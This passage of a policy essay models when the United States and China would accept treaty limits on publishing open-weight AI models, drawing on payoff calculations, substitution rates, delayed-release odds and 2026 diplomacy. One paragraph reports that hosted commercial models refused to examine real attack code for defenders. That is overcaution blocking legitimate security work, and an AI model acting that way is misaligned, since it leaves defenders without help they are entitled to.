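|---|---|---|
| 4 | More than 60% | Never |
| 6 | More than 40% | If neither has a 60% chance or better |
| 8 | More than 20% | If neither has an 80% chance or better |
| More than 10 | Any | Always |

The odds currently favor the United States. If both governments gave China a 25% chance of being ahead when the limit took effect, the United States would accept the limit if h were above 2.5, but China would accept it only if h were above 7.5.

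The assumption in this version that the trailing party receives h is generous, because a leader that would have stayed closed anyway has given up nothing. The gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as restraint by developers in other countries. A state that gains h only when it is ahead accepts if qh > (1 − q)b. With b = 10 and h = 4, it needs a chance of leading above about 71%, and at even odds h would have to be more than 10.

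A leader may also want to stay open, as Nvidia might and as Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek would. Let c be what the limit costs such a country while it is ahead. It accepts if

h > (1 − q)b + qc

If b = 10, c = 4 and each side is equally likely to lead, both accept limits only if h is more than 7. A country with h = 4 would refuse even if it were certain to lead. If c is also 10, a country values openness equally whether it is ahead or behind, so it accepts limits only if h is more than 10, and taking the lead will not make it more willing to accept them.

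Narrowing the limit changes the result more than any of this. A rule that covered only models able to carry out serious cyberattacks or help make biological weapons would leave Chinese companies free to publish most of what their customers want. If the narrower rule cut b from 10 to 2 and h only from 4 to 3, each country would accept it even if it were sure of being behind.

These numbers are invented, and a government would struggle to find real ones because lost users and prevented attacks have no common unit. It may also set b very high if it fears that the first country to build a large enough lead will dominate everyone else.

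### Limits that stay put and limits that move

Negotiators would also have to choose between a fixed capability limit and one that depends on what other developers have already made available. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking skill and the best closed model on sale scores 80. A trailing developer then builds four models, one after another.

| New model's score | Fixed limit of 70 | No more than 5 points above the best open model | Below the best closed model on sale |
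|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 68 | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 72 | Withhold | Publish | Publish |
| 76 | Withhold | Publish | Publish |

The fixed limit stops the developer at 70. Under the limit based on open models, each release raises the permitted level for the next, so that limit would prevent only a sudden jump, such as going straight from 60 to 76.

A limit based on the best closed model would be the easiest for a trailing party to accept, since it binds only a developer that reaches the front. But b and h would be close to zero, because the trailing party could keep publishing almost everything it makes. As with DeepSeek's relative thresholds, the leader alone could also move the limit by choosing whether to sell a stronger model.

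A fixed limit ties the rule to what a model can do, which is what matters to a victim, but developers bound by it fall further behind over time. When the closed frontier reaches 120, a developer held at 70 is 50 points behind instead of 10. A country that accepted the limit when the gap was small could find it intolerable a few years later.

Outsiders can undermine a fixed limit as well. If a developer in a country that had not signed published a model that scored 75, attackers could download it, and a member that withheld a model scoring 72 would lose users without preventing much harm. Defences also improve, so a model that could break into most banks this year may be nearly harmless once the banks fix the flaws it can find. The right limit therefore depends partly on how fast defenders work, which neither kind of rule takes into account.

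### Who has to wait

Commey divides the people a limit affects into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as hostile states and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy on its output or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, many of them small organisations, may find it harder than a hostile state to get a good substitute. A limit delays each group only until it finds something good enough for the task.

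Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If a published model would be worth u to a group, then publication adds, on average,

u × e^(−λt)

to what the group would have had after t years anyway. The table gives the results after one year. The top row uses Commey's baseline rates and assumes that the model is equally useful to both sides, and the others are worked cases from the paper.

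| Case | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Slow adversaries | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Fast adversaries who get five times as much from the model | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

At the baseline rates, a limit on release deprives defenders of slightly more than it deprives adversaries. It works much better when adversaries are slow to find substitutes. In the last case, adversaries find substitutes quickly, but the limit still holds them back more than it does defenders because the model is so useful to adversaries.

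The table leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have few substitutes, so a limit delays them almost completely. Delaying them can be a good reason for a limit even when a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Commey finds that withholding the model then does not weaken the state and takes a tool away from defenders, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or lasting damage. The size of recent models somewhat reduces the benefit of a limit. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a petty criminal would probably have to rent a hosted copy, and the host could watch for misuse.

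In a simplified version of the model, Commey also works out how quickly adversaries must find substitutes before publication becomes the better choice. The turning point is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate on future harms and benefits, 0.35 a year in the baseline. θ is the advantage of withholding the model if adversaries could never find a substitute, as a share of all the harm they would do with the model. If θ is 0.8, λ* is 1.4, so withholding is better as long as adversaries would wait more than about eight and a half months on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.5, they would have to wait nearly three years on average. If θ is 1 or more, withholding is better no matter how quickly they find one.

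AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, which is shorter than either of those waits. This counts only weakly against withholding a model by itself, because the gap between two models is different from the time a particular attacker needs to obtain and use one, which nobody has measured.

Commey's other inputs are illustrative too. Across 2,048 combinations of them, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, publishing after a head start for defenders was best in 31%, and permanent control was best in 18%. With wider ranges for the inputs, permanent control's share rose to 32%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities, but they show that no single release policy is best for every combination of inputs.

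An international limit can work where one country's restraint fails, because foreign releases are a source of substitutes. In Commey's model, the rates for different sources add up. If foreign open models accounted for 0.65 of the adversaries' baseline rate of 0.95, and theft, copying and their own research for the other 0.30, an agreement that ended foreign releases would lengthen their average wait from about one year to more than three. China can therefore offer the United States a delay that no American law could achieve. But the agreement would also lengthen the wait for defenders, who have fewer other sources, so it would have to give them access in some other way.

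### Keeping a promise after the ranking changes

A state that signs when it is equally likely to lead or trail may regret it later. With b = 10 and h = 6, both sides accept at first, but the one that ends up trailing is then giving up 10 to receive 6. It has a reason to leave the agreement, and a single release would do irreversible damage.

The leader could not credibly threaten to publish its own weights in reply, because it wants to keep them private. It would need to offer something the trailing party values and could lose.

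Governments may find it easier to agree on a release limit before they know which country will lead when it takes effect. In 2026 both governments know who leads, so the limit would have to start at a later date or at a capability level that no model has reached. A later start may bring each country's odds of leading closer to even, but it also gives developers longer to publish dangerous models. Agreeing early would help the governments sign the limit but not keep to it, because they will eventually learn who leads.

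The leader could compensate the trailing party with guaranteed hosted access to the leader's best models. If that access is worth v to the trailing party and costs the leader k, the trailing party stays when h + v > b and the leader stays when h > k. With b = 10 and h = 4, the access would have to be worth more than 6 and cost less than 4. This is possible because a leader with plenty of chips can often serve a model for much less than it is worth to the user. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 includes a similar trade, in which countries without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them and nuclear powers promised to share civilian technology.

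The leader could threaten to cut off the trailing country's access to its models if that country published a forbidden model. This threat is more believable than a threat by the leader to publish its own weights. But the leader could also cut off access for other reasons, as Washington did to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June. A trailing country might insist on hosting the model on its own territory, but the leader would then worry about the model being stolen. No ministry would send its military secrets to a rival's model.

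Hosted commercial models may refuse to examine real attack code for defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July. Commey suggests giving critical organisations a vetted model to run on their own machines without publishing it, or letting identified emergency teams ask a provider for a special mode with detailed logs. An agreement could require the leading country to offer both options to foreign hospitals and power companies.

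**Delayed release.** A waiting period would cost the trailing party less than a ban, and selected defenders could use the time to put protection in place. The chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate of finishing, λ is the adversaries' rate of finding a substitute and τ is the waiting period in years.

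| Waiting period | Commey's baseline: defenders need 5 months on average, adversaries about a year | Slow defenders: they need 2 years on average, adversaries 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 1% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Permanent | 72% | 11% |

Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing the weights of Kimi K3, which would be far too short a delay by this calculation. At the baseline rates, a six-month delay would provide most of the possible benefit, but slow defenders would gain little from any delay. A treaty could therefore make publication depend on repairs to important software as well as on the time elapsed.

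Even a six-month delay would be expensive for a developer. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 100 days after the weights of Kimi K3. At that pace, a six-month rule would mean that it always released the weights of a model it had already replaced. It could still sell hosted access to its newer model, but foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers would not buy it.

A state risks less by joining a treaty if it can renegotiate on a fixed date, say after two years, but that date also gives the trailing party a convenient moment to leave. Commey proposes reviewing a release decision when a new foreign model appears, running a model becomes much cheaper, someone removes a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to deliver the protection they promised. A treaty could use the same list. All four events concern the level of danger, so a country could not demand a review merely because it had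 lost market share.

A release limit would be easier to monitor than a limit on training, since publication is visible to everyone and training can be kept secret. But discovering a violation after publication is too late to prevent harm, and a government could claim that weights it had released deliberately had been stolen. The parties would therefore need to test models before release, using methods both trusted.

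### What the diplomacy of 2026 produced

Governments discussed AI extensively in 2026 but did not agree on a limit for open weights. In July, 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The ministry's account does not mention open models. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had signed by the end of the month, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

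Alex He points out that none of the original signatories was Western, and that the launch statements did not explicitly commit China to open models. Beijing could therefore accept a release limit without breaking the agreement. Doing so would still disappoint members that joined to get easier access to AI, many of which have no frontier developer. They would lose free models and, unlike China, have no prospect of taking the lead.

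The talks between China and the United States grew out of a summit in May (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). The two sides held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

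The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. This is the part of the talks most relevant to open weights, because a fixed limit would require both countries to measure capability in the same way. At the earlier summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That promise restricts both sides about equally whoever is ahead, which may help explain why they could make it.

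The American position does not match the simplest version of the calculation, in which a leader welcomes limits. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He was talking about guardrails in general, many of which would slow closed laboratories as well as open ones. His administration also wants American open models to succeed. In the calculation, c is above zero for the United States. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that trusts its lead to protect it will put a low value on h.

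Washington has also resisted new international institutions. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the White House would press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create AI oversight bodies. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants global action on AI that humans may not be able to control. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its coming G20 presidency to lead this effort, but only if the United States and China take part.

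Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people," in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. Laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

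This proposal would limit what laboratories build rather than what they publish, so it would affect the leader first. The limit is tied to human ability, which stays roughly constant when a rival releases a new model, so it would not loosen as a relative release limit does. One agreement could balance this limit with a release limit, so that the trailing party published less and the leader slowed down until its safeguards were ready. But the agreement could still favour the leader if those safeguards work only with hosted access.

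Chinese commentators already suspect that American safety proposals work this way. In the China Daily article, the columnist Li Yang described Amodei's call for mandatory testing and tighter chip controls as protection for "a closed-source monopoly business model". An expert quoted by Ma in Global Times accused unnamed parties of using a "security" narrative to "cement a dominant position". However, the tests Amodei proposed would apply to closed models too.

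The suspicion is reasonable even if the danger is real, because a leader that proposes a release limit would give up very little under it. The leader could respond by making a concession of its own, such as guaranteeing hosted access, slowing development or loosening chip restrictions. Amodei has said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China, so a shared pause might be such a concession, but tighter chip controls would add to the suspicion. Americans would have equally good reason to be suspicious if China took the lead and then proposed a release limit.

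### If both countries reached the front

A Chinese reversal could make agreement easier. If Chinese companies caught up and began to keep their best models closed, they would lose little from a release limit, just as Anthropic would lose little now. If b fell from 10 to 3, China would accept a limit at h = 4 whatever it thought of its chances. The shift towards protection that Alex He expects would have this effect.

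The United States might not become less willing in return, since its laboratories could keep selling closed models from second place. If b were also 3 for the United States, it too would accept a limit for h = 4 when sure of being behind. Two countries with closed flagship models would also share an interest in keeping powerful hacking tools away from criminals. Chinese openness could therefore make a limit harder to negotiate, and people who want limits could have reason to welcome its end.

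If the two countries were level and both already withholding their best models, a treaty between them to limit release would change little at first. It would matter mainly if one of them later fell behind and wanted to publish again. The treaty might then hold that country back, provided the other had promised it something it would not want to lose. That promise would be easier to negotiate while the two were level, because neither would know which of them would later need it.

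The agreement would also have to cover developers in other countries. If the Chinese companies withdrew, the French company Mistral would have its best chance yet to lead in open models. France would then be the trailing party with the most to lose from a limit, and developing countries that had relied on free Chinese models might turn to French ones. If China and the United States wrote the rules alone, France could make the same complaint Chinese commentators make now, and a single French release above the limit would give everyone the substitute the agreement was meant to prevent.
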